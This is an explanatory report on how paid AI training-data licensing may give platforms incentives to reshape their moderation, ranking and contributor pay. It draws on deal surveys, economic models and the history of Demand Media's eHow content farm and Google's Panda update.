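# Paid data licensing and platforms' incentives to shape content for AI training

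## What AI developers buy from platforms, and why it might change what gets published

In data licensing, AI developers pay for the right to use a body of content, usually with access to a feed or a set of files. The sellers include discussion sites such as Reddit, stock photograph libraries such as Shutterstock, news publishers and academic presses. Most of the buyers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Developers took much of their early training text from the open web without paying for it, but since about 2023 they have also signed licensing contracts. The largest deal surveyed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) is an agreement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to pay the newspaper group News Corp roughly $250 million over five years.

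A platform with a customer that large has a reason to care what the customer wants. Platform operators decide what to accept and remove (moderation), what order people see things in (ranking), and how to reward contributors, whether with money, badges or reach (user incentives). Content shaping means changing any of these to make content worth more to AI buyers. It would matter because models learn judgments and manners from text as well as facts. A developer that thinks it is buying a record of how people talk to one another might be buying text that its own payments helped to produce.

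### What a license covers

Developers often already have the most obvious thing a platform can sell, its archive of everything on the site up to the date of the contract. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* describes the company gaining access to Reddit's Data API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. The API supplies posts in real time and in structured form, along with "enhanced signals" that help Google interpret them. Google added that the agreement did not change its existing use of Reddit's public pages, which already included training. So Google gained speed, tidier formatting, the signals (which it did not list) and perhaps some legal reassurance.

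Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, discloses more about its signals. *Stack Exchange knowledge is for everyone (and now available on Snowflake Marketplace)* (2025) lists questions, answers, comments, tags and votes from the main site and about 150 sister sites, plus metadata that indicates quality. On its sales page for AI companies, Stack Overflow offers continuous access to more than 58 million questions and answers with feedback from users and moderators. Votes are useful to developers as ready-made labels. If one answer has three hundred votes and another answer to the same question has none, a developer can drop the second or train a model to prefer the first. Changing a platform's voting or moderation rules therefore changes what the buyer receives, even if users write exactly the same things.

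A buyer can use the material for training or for retrieval. In training, the text is used to set the model's weights, and nobody needs to consult the source again. In retrieval, an AI product looks the content up when a user asks a question and bases its answer on it, often with a citation. The industry calls this "grounding" or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It exists largely because a model's training goes out of date. In Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing*, Martin Alderson of the consultancy Catch Metrics put the lag at up to six months. Each retrieval of a page can also be counted, whereas training blends each page with a vast number of others. Jia and colleagues treat measuring a single source's contribution to a trained model as an open research problem.

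Contracts have been moving toward retrieval. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 2 deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 licensing deals by September 2026, sees training fading from them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). This does not show that developers have stopped training on publishers' work. Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade association, explains in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) that AI companies have already trained on large volumes of it, so negotiations focus on continuing access. The association rejects the idea of separate markets for training and retrieval, since the same article can be used for training, fine-tuning and live answers. Publishers have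 an obvious interest in charging for all of these uses, but the Reddit agreement supports their view, because Google's description of it covers display and training in the same sentence.

### How buyers pay

Under a flat fee, the buyer pays a fixed sum for access over a set term, regardless of what the seller publishes or how much of it the buyer uses. The Associated Press, for instance, signed a two-year flat-fee deal with OpenAI for an undisclosed amount.

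A volume payment grows with the number of items supplied or included in a dataset. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that HarperCollins licenses books for $5,000 a title, split evenly with the author, and that video sells for $1 to $4 a minute.

A usage payment grows with how often an AI product retrieves, cites or relies on the content. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google has been testing such a scheme, which pays a publisher only when Google judges that the publisher's content "significantly" contributed to an AI answer.

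The first wave of deals, in 2023 and 2024, consisted mostly of flat annual fees for training, according to Quartz (2026), and usage-based payments have become more common since. Many contracts combine forms of payment. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* describes a deal in which Microsoft pays the academic publisher Taylor & Francis more than $10 million for initial access and then a recurring sum through 2027. In the same article, Mark Howard, the chief operating officer of TIME, says much of the magazine's licensing revenue is variable. The amounts also vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, puts the top direct deals at up to $50 million a year, mostly for the largest groups. At the low end, a million visits from AI crawlers paying a tenth of a cent a page would bring in $1,000.

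The form of payment determines what a seller gains by changing its content. Payment by the minute favors long footage. Payment by use favors whatever AI products tend to select and credit, which may not be what human readers like best. For example, under a collective license that Yahoo was the first to buy, payouts depend on how an AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, and content used only to check a fact may earn less (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). A flat fee doesn't depend on what the seller publishes during the term, but a seller who doubts the deal will be renewed might still consider what would make the buyer return. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, told Digiday that many publishers did not expect their early training deals to renew.

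### Seventy-three public deals

Jia and colleagues, a group based mainly at Virginia Tech, compiled 73 deals dated from 2016 to 2025. They worked from public announcements, press reports and company filings, and checked the result against other people's lists. News organizations account for 26 of the deals, image collections for 16, academic sources for 15 and sites with user-generated content for 14. The remaining two involve a health-data company and a music distributor. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 deals, Google in 6 and the AI search company Perplexity in 3. The buyer's name is not public in at least eight.

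Sixteen of the 73 deals have a public price. Six share revenue with the people or firms that made the content, and a figure is available for only one of those, the HarperCollins deal, in which the author's half of the payment is $2,500 a book. Six may overstate how many deals pay contributors, the people who write or upload the material, because Perplexity and the AI company ProRata share revenue with news publishers, who may or may not pass it on to reporters.

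The disclosed prices add up to $677.3 million, but this total is not a reliable measure of the market's size. It includes all five years of the News Corp contract but only one year of Google's payments to Reddit, and it uses the low end of every range. It counts Taylor & Francis's deal with Microsoft as $10 million, leaving out the recurring payments. Four of the listed entries are lawsuits, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, and a few more have an unclear status. The two oldest are hospital partnerships of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and have little to do with publishing. These problems don't undermine the main finding that most terms are secret and most contributors get nothing.

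Oderinwale and Kazlauskas reach a similar result from an overlapping set of public deals, finding that 7 of 24 major deals pay the original creators. They call their collection an "incomplete but representative picture" of the market. Jia and colleagues are more convincing here because they warn that their own list probably undercounts deals and leans toward large, English-language and American ones. Nobody can tell whether a sample is representative of contracts that outsiders haven't seen. For example, Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the multi-year deal came to light in November 2026 because Roger Lynch, the magazine group's former chief executive, disclosed it.

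Because 57 of 73 prices are missing, researchers can't sort many platforms by the size and form of their fees and compare what each accepted and promoted before and after signing. Even with the prices, they would need the contract terms. A contract might require a minimum number of new posts a month or limit machine-written text, and outsiders would see only that the site had changed its rules. The finished datasets don't supply the missing information either, since audits have found many gaps in their license records. Researchers are left to study companies one at a time, using what each has told investors, users and reporters.

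### From the fee to the posts

For licensing money to change what people publish, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The fee depends on the content.
2. The platform can tell what raises the fee.
3. The platform changes its moderation, ranking or user incentives to suit.
4. Contributors respond to the change.

If any one of these fails, the money may still enrich the platform, but it does not shape the content by this route.

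The usage payments above show that fees can depend on content, and at least one large platform has wanted to go further. Reddit's executives have floated "dynamic pricing", under which the company would earn more as AI answers came to rely on it more, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Quartz still described this as under discussion in 2026. Media and the Machine's *Reddit’s New AI Licensing Deal Shows How Content Co.s Get Paid Next* distinguishes it from ordinary metering, which counts how much the buyer consumes, because a dynamic price would also rise with how important the material proved to be.

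Knowing what raises the fee is harder, and this may be the weakest link in the chain. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* promises that publishers in its marketplace will get reports on how AI products have used and valued their content, information a seller would need in order to adapt. Google's pilot gives publishers much less. Davies and Guaglione describe a dashboard that shows a monthly earnings figure without explaining how Google calculated it, so a publisher would struggle to tell which article earned the money.

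Sellers can also test their data themselves. Stack Overflow reports that further training on its data raised the share of "perfect" answers from 14% to 32% for one open model and from 37% to 55% for another. The company took some of its thousand test questions from its own network of sites, which favors models trained on data from those sites. Tests like this also compare a model trained on the whole collection with one that wasn't, so they can help sell the data but don't show moderators which posts to encourage.

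Even if the platform does know, it still has to want the change, and it will weigh the extra fee against any loss of readers and advertising. Columbia Journalism Review, citing Bloomberg, reported that Reddit had proposed that Google encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums, so that the traffic would generate material for future training. This clearly links a license to the supply of new posts, but it is only a proposal, and Reddit would presumably want more active users even if no one trained on their posts.

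Contributors do not always respond as a platform would like. After Stack Overflow announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2024, some users tried to delete their old posts, and the company suspended their accounts, citing terms under which contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to it. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds" among 100 million users. Jia and colleagues also warn that any system that pays for data by a defined metric encourages people to optimize for the metric at the expense of the data's real quality.

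A license and a new rule at the same company are therefore not enough to establish content shaping. Each case also depends on whether the change came after the deal, whether the company gave licensing as the reason, whether the licensing money was large enough to matter relative to its other income, and what else could explain the change.

A platform that hopes to sell its data might change its content or rules before it signs a deal, so a change that came before the deal weakens the case that licensing was the cause but doesn't rule it out. A large fee shows only that the platform had a motive. A company's statement to investors that it changed a rule to please AI buyers is strong evidence, but silence is weak evidence either way when the contract is secret.

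Changes at a platform that licenses its data can have other causes that are easy to miss. Columbia Journalism Review credits Reddit's licensing deals with making the site appear more often in search results. But the same article reports that an update to Google's search ranking, which favored forums generally, nearly tripled Reddit's readership, from 132 million in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024. Reddit announced its license with Google in February 2024, six months into that period. Brands have also been flooding some threads with AI-generated posts to improve their own visibility, which changes Reddit's content without any change to Reddit's rules.

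## When a licensing fee is large enough to change a platform's rules

A platform has a financial reason to change its rules for AI buyers only if the extra license money exceeds what the change costs it elsewhere. Its profit can be written as

profit = R + L − C

where R is reader revenue (advertising, subscriptions and anything else that depends on people visiting), L is license revenue and C is cost. Take a forum that is thinking of banning joke replies. An AI developer that wants clean questions and answers might pay more for the result, while some regulars would find the place duller and visit less. L goes up and R goes down. The ban raises profit if the rise in L is larger than the fall in R plus the cost of enforcing the ban.

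### What each form of payment rewards

Under a flat fee, L is the same with or without the ban, so until renewal approached, the forum would judge the ban only by its effect on readers and costs.

Under a volume payment, L equals a price per item times the number of items, so each extra item brings in the full price. The platform gains from any rule that attracts more items, as long as each one costs it less than that price in enforcement and lost readers. The items' quality matters only if the buyer checks it. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), which models how AI search erodes the websites it draws on, argues that charging AI companies for each page they crawl separates good content from bad only if the buyer has a credible estimate of what the content is worth and refuses to pay more. The paper also proposes a license price proportional to a publisher's flow of new content, so that the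 money supports new work and not the archive. That might keep some newsrooms open, but it also directly rewards publishing more.

Under a usage payment, each extra use brings in money, so a publisher's income depends on what counts as a use. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares three rules for dividing payment when several publishers have reported the same fact. The buyer can split the money equally among them, give it to whoever published first, or reward contributions that no other publisher could replace. Equal splitting rewards repeating what others have reported, the first-publication rule rewards speed, and the third rule rewards having something nobody else has. In the paper's test on AI answers to 1,974 search queries about one heavily covered news episode, established outlets with large newsgathering operations received 42% of the value under equal splitting and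 46% to 50% under the first-publication rule. Switching from the first rule to the second could therefore raise their income by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

In practice, publishers may not know which rule applies. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes the compensation rules of AI search companies as opaque, with no clear evidence that payment depends on a source's relevance to the answer.

### The threshold

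Suppose a rule change raises license revenue by a share g and lowers reader revenue by a share l, and leave enforcement costs aside. The platform gains g × L and loses l × R. If s is licensing's share of total revenue, the change pays when

g × s > l × (1 − s), which rearranges to s > l / (g + l).

Suppose a rule change raises licensing revenue by g = 20% and cuts other revenue by l = 2%. The change increases total revenue only if licensing makes up more than 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%, of the total. A company with $100 million in revenue, including $10 million from licensing, would gain $2 million and lose $1.8 million. If only $5 million came from licensing, it would gain $1 million and lose $1.9 million, so it should keep the existing rule.

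The threshold depends only on the ratio of g to l, so a change with half the effect on both revenues has the same threshold. Licensing has to reach 20% of revenue if readers mind more and l is 5%, but only 2.4% if they barely notice and l is 0.5%.

A small licensing share therefore limits how much reader revenue a platform would give up to shape content, but doesn't rule out shaping. A platform that earns 2% of its revenue from licensing and could raise that income by a fifth would accept a loss of up to about 0.4% of reader revenue. Large platforms make many small decisions about moderation and ranking, and some of them probably reduce reader revenue very little. An outsider can sometimes work out the licensing share from a company's accounts (Reddit's, for example) but will rarely know how much licensing income the platform would gain or how much reader revenue it would lose.

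Costs move the threshold too. If enforcement takes 0.5% of total revenue, the threshold rises from 9% to about 11%. But a license dollar may leave more profit than an advertising dollar, because the platform has already paid for the content and needs few staff to sell it again. If the platform makes 90 cents of profit on each extra license dollar and loses 60 cents of profit with each dollar of reader revenue, the 9% threshold drops to about 6%.

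Licensing's share of revenue can also rise without a higher fee. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) examines the dilemma of a firm whose licensed content may strengthen a direct competitor. If a site earns 5% of its revenue from licensing, and AI products then draw away half its readers and half its reader revenue, the same fee becomes 9.5% of the remaining revenue. A ban on jokes that would have lost the site money a year earlier is now profitable.

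### Renewal and investors

The prospect of renewal gives a flat fee some of the effect of a variable one, but the incentive is weaker. Suppose the contract has a year to run, the platform sees a 50% chance of a three-year renewal, and the new rule would raise the renewed fee by 20%. The platform would bear four years of reader losses for three years of extra fees that it might not get. Its effective g is 20% × 3/4 × 1/2, or 7.5%, and the threshold rises from 9% to about 21%. The platform could reduce these losses by waiting until just before the negotiations to adopt the rule, provided the buyer judges the site by its recent posts.

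The calculation changes if the rule affects whether the buyer renews, because the whole fee is then at stake. If the change would raise the chance of renewal from 50% to 80% at the same fee, the effective g is 30% × 3/4, or 22.5%, and the threshold is about 8%. So a platform unsure of renewal could have a weaker or stronger incentive than one on a variable payment. Publishers who expect the deal to lapse whatever they do have no such incentive.

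Investors could lower the threshold if they value a dollar of license revenue more than a dollar of advertising, perhaps because they expect licensing to grow faster. Managers who hold shares would then act as though g were larger. If investors count each license dollar double, the threshold falls from 9% to just under 5%. If they care mainly about the number of users and count each license dollar as half, it rises to about 17%. These figures are only arithmetic, and showing that a particular company's managers felt such pressure would require evidence from that company.

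### When readers and buyers want the same thing

Some changes, such as removing spam, please both groups. In these cases l is negative and the threshold disappears, because the change raises both revenues. A platform would often make such a change without any license.

Licensing can still determine whether a platform makes an expensive change. Suppose better spam filtering would raise reader revenue by 1% and license revenue by 20%, at a cost of 1.5% of total revenue. A platform with no licensing income would not make the change, but one that earned more than about 2.6% of its revenue from licensing would. This is still content shaping, though few readers would object, and outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance. The clearest evidence of content shaping would be changes that AI buyers want and readers dislike, but these require the largest licensing share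 to be worthwhile for the platform.

Contributors' interests can differ from those of both readers and AI developers, who might each prefer one tidy answer to ten overlapping ones. If the platform removes the other nine, the people who wrote them have less reason to write another.

### Paying for what can be measured

So far g has stood for whatever the buyer pays for, but buyers can pay only for what they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why this matters in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, their study of an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the debate over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well.

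In the model, the worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output, and the cost of effort depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it among tasks. The worker therefore puts each extra hour into the task where it earns the most, and spends no time on an unpaid task when another task pays.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finished on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The proof depends on an assumption economists often leave out, that people will do some work without any incentive and will divide it as the employer asks. The theory also suggests why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and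 a staff reporter a fixed salary.

When the two tasks compete only partly, the best rate for the measured one depends on the quantity

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂),

which the full formula then scales down for risk and measurement error. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction compares how the two tasks affect the worker's costs, and it equals the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort added. If the tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay a higher rate. If the measured task crowds out something valuable enough, the whole quantity can fall to zero or below.

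In data licensing, the AI developer is like the employer and the platform is like the worker. The developer can count posts, votes and citations, but it is much harder to measure whether the person who recommended a repair had actually tried it, or whether a reply was candid. Payment per post or per citation therefore encourages the platform to increase the count, and contributors have the same incentive if the platform rewards them by that count.

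A platform on a flat license fee is not much like a worker on a fixed wage, because advertisers already pay it for attention, which is measurable and has well-known side effects. A usage payment adds a second measured reward. If AI products selected for accuracy where advertising rewards outrage, the combination could be better than advertising alone. The 1991 result shows the risk of rewarding one measured thing while neglecting what it displaces, and that risk applies to clicks as much as to citations.

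Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe solutions. Manufacturers who pay by the piece often inspect quality closely. Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A platform could similarly pay a separate group of contributors to produce data for AI buyers and leave the rules of its public forums unchanged.

### Two models of platforms that train their own AI

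Two recent models describe what happens to contributors when a platform uses their work to build its own AI product. Both show how the platform's need for data changes the way it treats contributors, though neither includes an outside buyer.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace, such as a stock photo site, with two creators, one of whom makes better work. Customers differ in taste and can buy from either creator or ask the platform's AI for something that suits them exactly. The AI improves when it trains on the work of more creators or better ones. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's. Each creator pays a cost to stay on the platform and takes her training data with her if she leaves.

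The model compares two policies. Under the first, creators must allow training as a condition of membership and earn only a share of their own sales. Under the second, they can refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI's revenue equally.

Without payment for data, the platform has to keep the price of human work low enough for the weaker creator to sell enough to break even, because she would otherwise leave and the AI would get worse. When the platform pays for data, her share of the AI revenue covers her costs, so the platform no longer needs her to sell anything. It raises the price of human work, customers move to the AI, and she remains only as a supplier of training data. The AI has the same quality and price under both policies.

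In one of the paper's examples, the two creators have quality of 0.7 and 0.4 and receive 30% of revenue. With these values, the paper's formulas give the following results.

| | Before the AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buying from the stronger creator | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers buying from the weaker creator | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers using the platform's AI | none available | 60.2% | 92.5% |
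| Customers buying nothing on the platform | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Price of creators' work | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |

Both creators earn more when the platform pays for data, including the one with no customers. Customers do worse, because those who still buy human work pay more and those who use the AI pay the most they are willing to. Total surplus (the combined gains of the platform, creators and customers) rises because more customers get something that fits their taste. In this example, the platform's profit is about 9% lower when it pays for data, so it would do so only if a law required it. The platform prefers to pay when creators' costs of staying are high enough.

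Within the model, the result still holds when customers need moderate effort to get what they want from the AI, though the weaker creator regains some sales if the effort is large enough. It also holds if the platform pays each creator according to her contribution to the AI's quality, unless the weaker creator's work contributes so little that her payment no longer covers her costs.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. A platform with permanent rights to old posts, which Stack Overflow claims to have, loses only future contributions when someone leaves, so it has less reason to protect that person's audience. The model also holds the quality of each creator's work fixed, so it can't show whether the weaker creator would start making something different. But her income no longer depends directly on pleasing customers, so the multitask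 argument suggests that, if she could choose what to make, she would make whatever the data payment rewarded.

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a limited version of that choice. Each creator decides how much quality to produce, at a cost that rises with quality, and how much of the work to share with the platform's AI. Better human work brings more visitors, who divide their attention between creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform pays creators a fraction of its AI revenue, divided in proportion to the quality each has shared.

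If quality levels are held fixed, each creator shares either everything or nothing, unless they are indifferent between the two. A creator shares if the offered fraction of AI revenue exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the creator's quality divided by the total quality of all human and AI content, excluding the creator's own contribution to the AI. Prominent creators have high thresholds because the AI competes with them and refusing to share makes it noticeably weaker. Small creators gain little by refusing, so their thresholds are low.

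If none of twenty equal creators is sharing, each needs an offer above 5% to share. Once nineteen share, the AI is a stronger competitor whether or not the last one does, and that creator's threshold falls to about 3.4% (if the AI turns each unit of shared quality into half a unit of its own). One creator's decision to share can therefore lead all the others to share. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves the group worse off.

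On a large platform, a small payment can be enough to get every creator to share. Paying a larger fraction may be more profitable, because it encourages creators to produce better work, which brings more visitors. In simulations, a more powerful AI lowered the minimum fraction needed for full sharing but raised the fraction that was best for the platform. As the number of creators grew, the platform earned more and the average creator earned less. Weak AI was better for creators and for the total quality of their work.

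The main model treats content quality as a single number that covers quantity, expertise and even how well the content fits current trends. It therefore assumes that whatever attracts readers also improves the AI, and it cannot represent a creator who makes content less attractive to readers to make it more useful for training, or the reverse. An extension with several topics comes closer because creators can move effort between topics, but it keeps the same assumption within each topic.

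### Models of moderation, ranking and outside buyers

In Luo and colleagues' model, the platform chooses whether to pay for data and then controls only price, while in Keinan and Ben-Porat's it controls only the fraction of revenue it shares. Neither paper models moderation or ranking, the two most direct ways for a platform to change what people see.

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) models a platform that steers content through what it pays creators. Creators can make something by hand at a cost, generate it with AI at no cost, or leave, and the platform can't tell handmade work from generated work. Without intervention, most creators use AI, which produces too much of some kinds of content and too little for niche tastes. Extra payments to some creators can bring back valuable handmade work and raise the platform's profit. Chaimanowong also warns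 that sharing training revenue according to how much each person contributes, as Shutterstock's fund for contributors does, could attract many AI-generated uploads unless the platform can detect them. However, the formal model has no license fee, and the platform's income comes from readers' engagement.

Other work covers moderation and ranking, but for platforms whose revenue depends on their audiences. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) studies rules that require creators to label AI-made content on a platform funded by advertising, subscriptions and donations. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* treats ranking as a balance between showing advertisements and giving creators enough exposure to keep them producing.

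*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models the outside buyer that these papers lack, but creators sell to it directly, with no platform to set rules. The buyer is an AI firm that is powerful enough to dictate prices and prefers representative data. It underpays all creators, especially the most original ones, so content becomes more typical. If a platform passed those prices on to its contributors, it would discourage unusual work without changing its moderation rules.

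Advertisers are the nearest precedent for paying customers who influence moderation without being readers. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, model advertisers who risk a backlash when their advertisements appear beside objectionable posts. They found that platforms moderate more as that risk grows if moderation is cheap. If it is expensive, moderation first increases with the risk and then declines. The threshold for a single rule change can't capture this reversal because it takes g as given, whereas advertisers in their model adjust what they pay. AI developers may also adjust what they pay when the content they license changes.

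## Content farms and Quora: what happened when traffic set the pay

Long before AI licensing, web search gave publishers a reason to choose their topics by formula. A page near the top of Google's results drew visitors, some of them clicked on advertisements, and the publisher could see which pages had earned back their cost. Demand Media built a large business by choosing topics this way. The question-and-answer site Quora later paid users for questions according to the traffic those questions drew, and the Chinese web portal Sina shared advertising revenue with its bloggers. The best causal evidence comes from Sina's program, because researchers could compare bloggers who joined with bloggers who didn't.

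### How Demand Media chose a title

Demand Media started in California in 2006 and commissioned how-to articles and videos from freelancers, mostly for its site eHow. Critics called it a "content farm". Software picked most of the topics. Daniel Roth described the process in Wired in 2009, and Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* quotes his description at length.

The software began with search terms from bulk data bought from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms. It looked up how much advertisers were bidding to appear beside them, and counted how many web pages already used them, since an article on the fifth page of Google's results would earn little. A second program, the Knowledge Engine, turned each promising term into something more specific that people wanted to know, and checked how much advertising money similarly worded titles had earned. Demand Media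 had learned that "best" and "how to" did well, while "history of" did badly. The result was a topic and its "lifetime value", the amount the company expected the article to earn.

In WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, Roth described how one title moved through the system. The software found that people were searching for "cake" and "butterfly", that advertisers paid well for the words, and that few pages contained both. It then found a longer search, roughly "cake decorating, butterfly, free, how to make". One proofreader earned eight cents for turning this into a headline, and another earned the same amount for improving it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelancer picked the title from a list and wrote the article for $15, and a copy editor received $2.50.

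So an article cost less than $18 in fees, and some could earn that back very quickly. Byron Reese, the company's chief innovation officer, told Roth that its most valuable topic was where to donate a car in Dallas. Advertisers paid $15 to $20 a click for "donate a car", and 17% of readers clicked on an ad when they saw the word "car". At those rates, advertisers would have paid $255 to $340 per hundred readers, though Google kept part of that. Reese had picked the best example, so most titles must have earned far less.

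The formula affected which subjects the company covered. Editors had originally chosen the topics, but Roth told WNYC that the software's titles turned out to be worth five times as much as theirs. He also said the company published so little news because keyword advertisers wanted to appear beside articles that led people to buy something, which political reporting rarely does.

### Fast, cheap and repetitive

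By late 2009, Demand Media was publishing about 4,000 articles and videos a day. The daily average reached 5,700 in the second quarter of 2010, from a pool of more than 10,000 freelancers, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. Poynter reported in 2009 that the company expected to pay its contributors $17 million that year.

A fixed fee per article rewarded speed. MediaShift (2010) interviewed a part-time college teacher who chose easy prompts and made himself write at least three pieces an hour, three hours a day. He earned about $45 an hour and said the hourly rate was what mattered to him. He had no stake in an article's traffic, because the company had already used the traffic forecast to decide what to offer him.

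Repetition is the clearest sign that search affected the content as well as the choice of subjects. In Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO*, the journalist Danny Sullivan found three eHow articles side by side on applying for a credit card online. Two had identical titles, and the third changed only the word order. Sullivan saw no benefit to readers and concluded that the variations existed to catch slightly different Google searches.

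The general quality of the articles is harder to establish. Roth thought some were worthless, some pretty good and none great. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to investors, describes copy editing, fact checking and an automated plagiarism check for text articles. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have expected an employer that pays by the piece to inspect the work in this way. But a fact checker working on an article about credit card applications would not necessarily know that the site already had two on the subject, or be paid to report the duplication.

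### Depending on Google twice over

Google sent eHow most of its readers and supplied many of the advertisements they saw. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), drawing on the company's IPO filing, attributed 60% of eHow's page views to Google search. Advertising and content arrangements with Google brought in 18% of the total revenue of Demand Media, eHow's owner, in 2009 and 29% in 2010. Some of the remaining revenue came from a large domain-name business that had little to do with articles.

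The company's accounts also relied on old articles continuing to attract readers. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) explained that Demand Media spread the cost of each article over five years, reasoning that most of its subjects would not go out of date. Even so, the company lost $22 million in 2009 and $6 million in the first half of 2010. An article about butterfly cakes may stay accurate for five years, but its income depends on Google ranking it well throughout.

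Investors accepted the risk, at least at first. Demand Media went public in January 2011 at $17 a share and closed its first day of trading at $22.65. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011) put the company's value at nearly $1.9 billion, more than the New York Times Company's.

### Panda

A month later, on February 24, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a major change to its search rankings. The change, code-named Panda, began in the United States and noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. It lowered sites that copied others or were "just not very useful" and raised sites with original research, reporting and analysis. Google did not name content farms, but eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* described them as the chief target.

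Google had recently given people a tool for blocking sites they disliked, and it did not use the tool's data in designing Panda. It reported that Panda affected 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. That is decent evidence that Panda matched searchers' preferences, although people's opinion of a site doesn't always match its accuracy.

eHow escaped at first. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?*, reported measurements by Sistrix in which eHow lost nothing while competitors such as Mahalo fell. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to English-language searches worldwide and began using some of the data on blocked sites. This second round affected only about 2% of American queries, but it reached eHow. Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gave a net fall of roughly 20% in eHow's visits from search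 engines and 12% in its total page views.

eHow's American audience peaked at 70.5 million visitors in March 2011 and fell by about a third, to 46.3 million, by September 2013, according to comScore figures in Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media told investors that eHow's decline began in the second quarter of 2011 and attributed it to Google's changes.

Demand Media's share price fell much further than its traffic. *Epic Fail*, a 2013 article in Variety, describes a 38% drop over two weeks after reports of the April change, and Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) put the loss since the stock market debut at nearly 69% by November. Demand Media reported that page views across all its own sites rose 26% in 2011. The company was still adding articles and owned other popular sites, so the total doesn't show how an average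 eHow page did. But the increase suggests that investors were reacting mainly to how easily Google could reduce the company's income. Google's share of Demand Media's revenue rose to 33% that year, and eHow's rose from 25% to 31%.

Demand Media then offered selected feature writers up to $350 a story, while the supply of ordinary assignments shrank. It told investors that it had begun changing how it produced and distributed content "in response to these changes by Google". The company acted within months of the new ranking rule, which put a large part of its income at stake, and few licensing cases are documented this well.

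The repairs did not save the business. Google adjusted its rankings again in November 2012, and by the end of 2013 the business was worth about a quarter of its peak value of more than $2 billion. Saul Hansell, who had briefly run AOL's rival content farm, told Variety that the underlying problem was that cheap freelancers without expertise wrote the articles, and readers realized they hadn't got an answer. If he is right, the weakness existed before Google's changes, which mostly made it hurt the business financially.

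### Google's rules on mass-produced pages

Panda ranked weak sites lower but did not forbid mass production. Google addressed the practice more directly in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), which announced a spam policy against "scaled content abuse". *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes the policy as covering the production of many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people, AI or both wrote them. Because the test is purpose, a large archive of useful articles is acceptable, while eHow's three credit card pages would be hard to defend even though human freelancers wrote them.

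Google has kept widening its spam rules in 2026. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reported that on May 15 Google clarified that its existing spam policies also apply to the AI-written answers in its search results. Writing pages to influence those answers can therefore count as spam. In October, Google extended its guidelines to a new category of search spam in user-generated content, according to Montti's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (2026).

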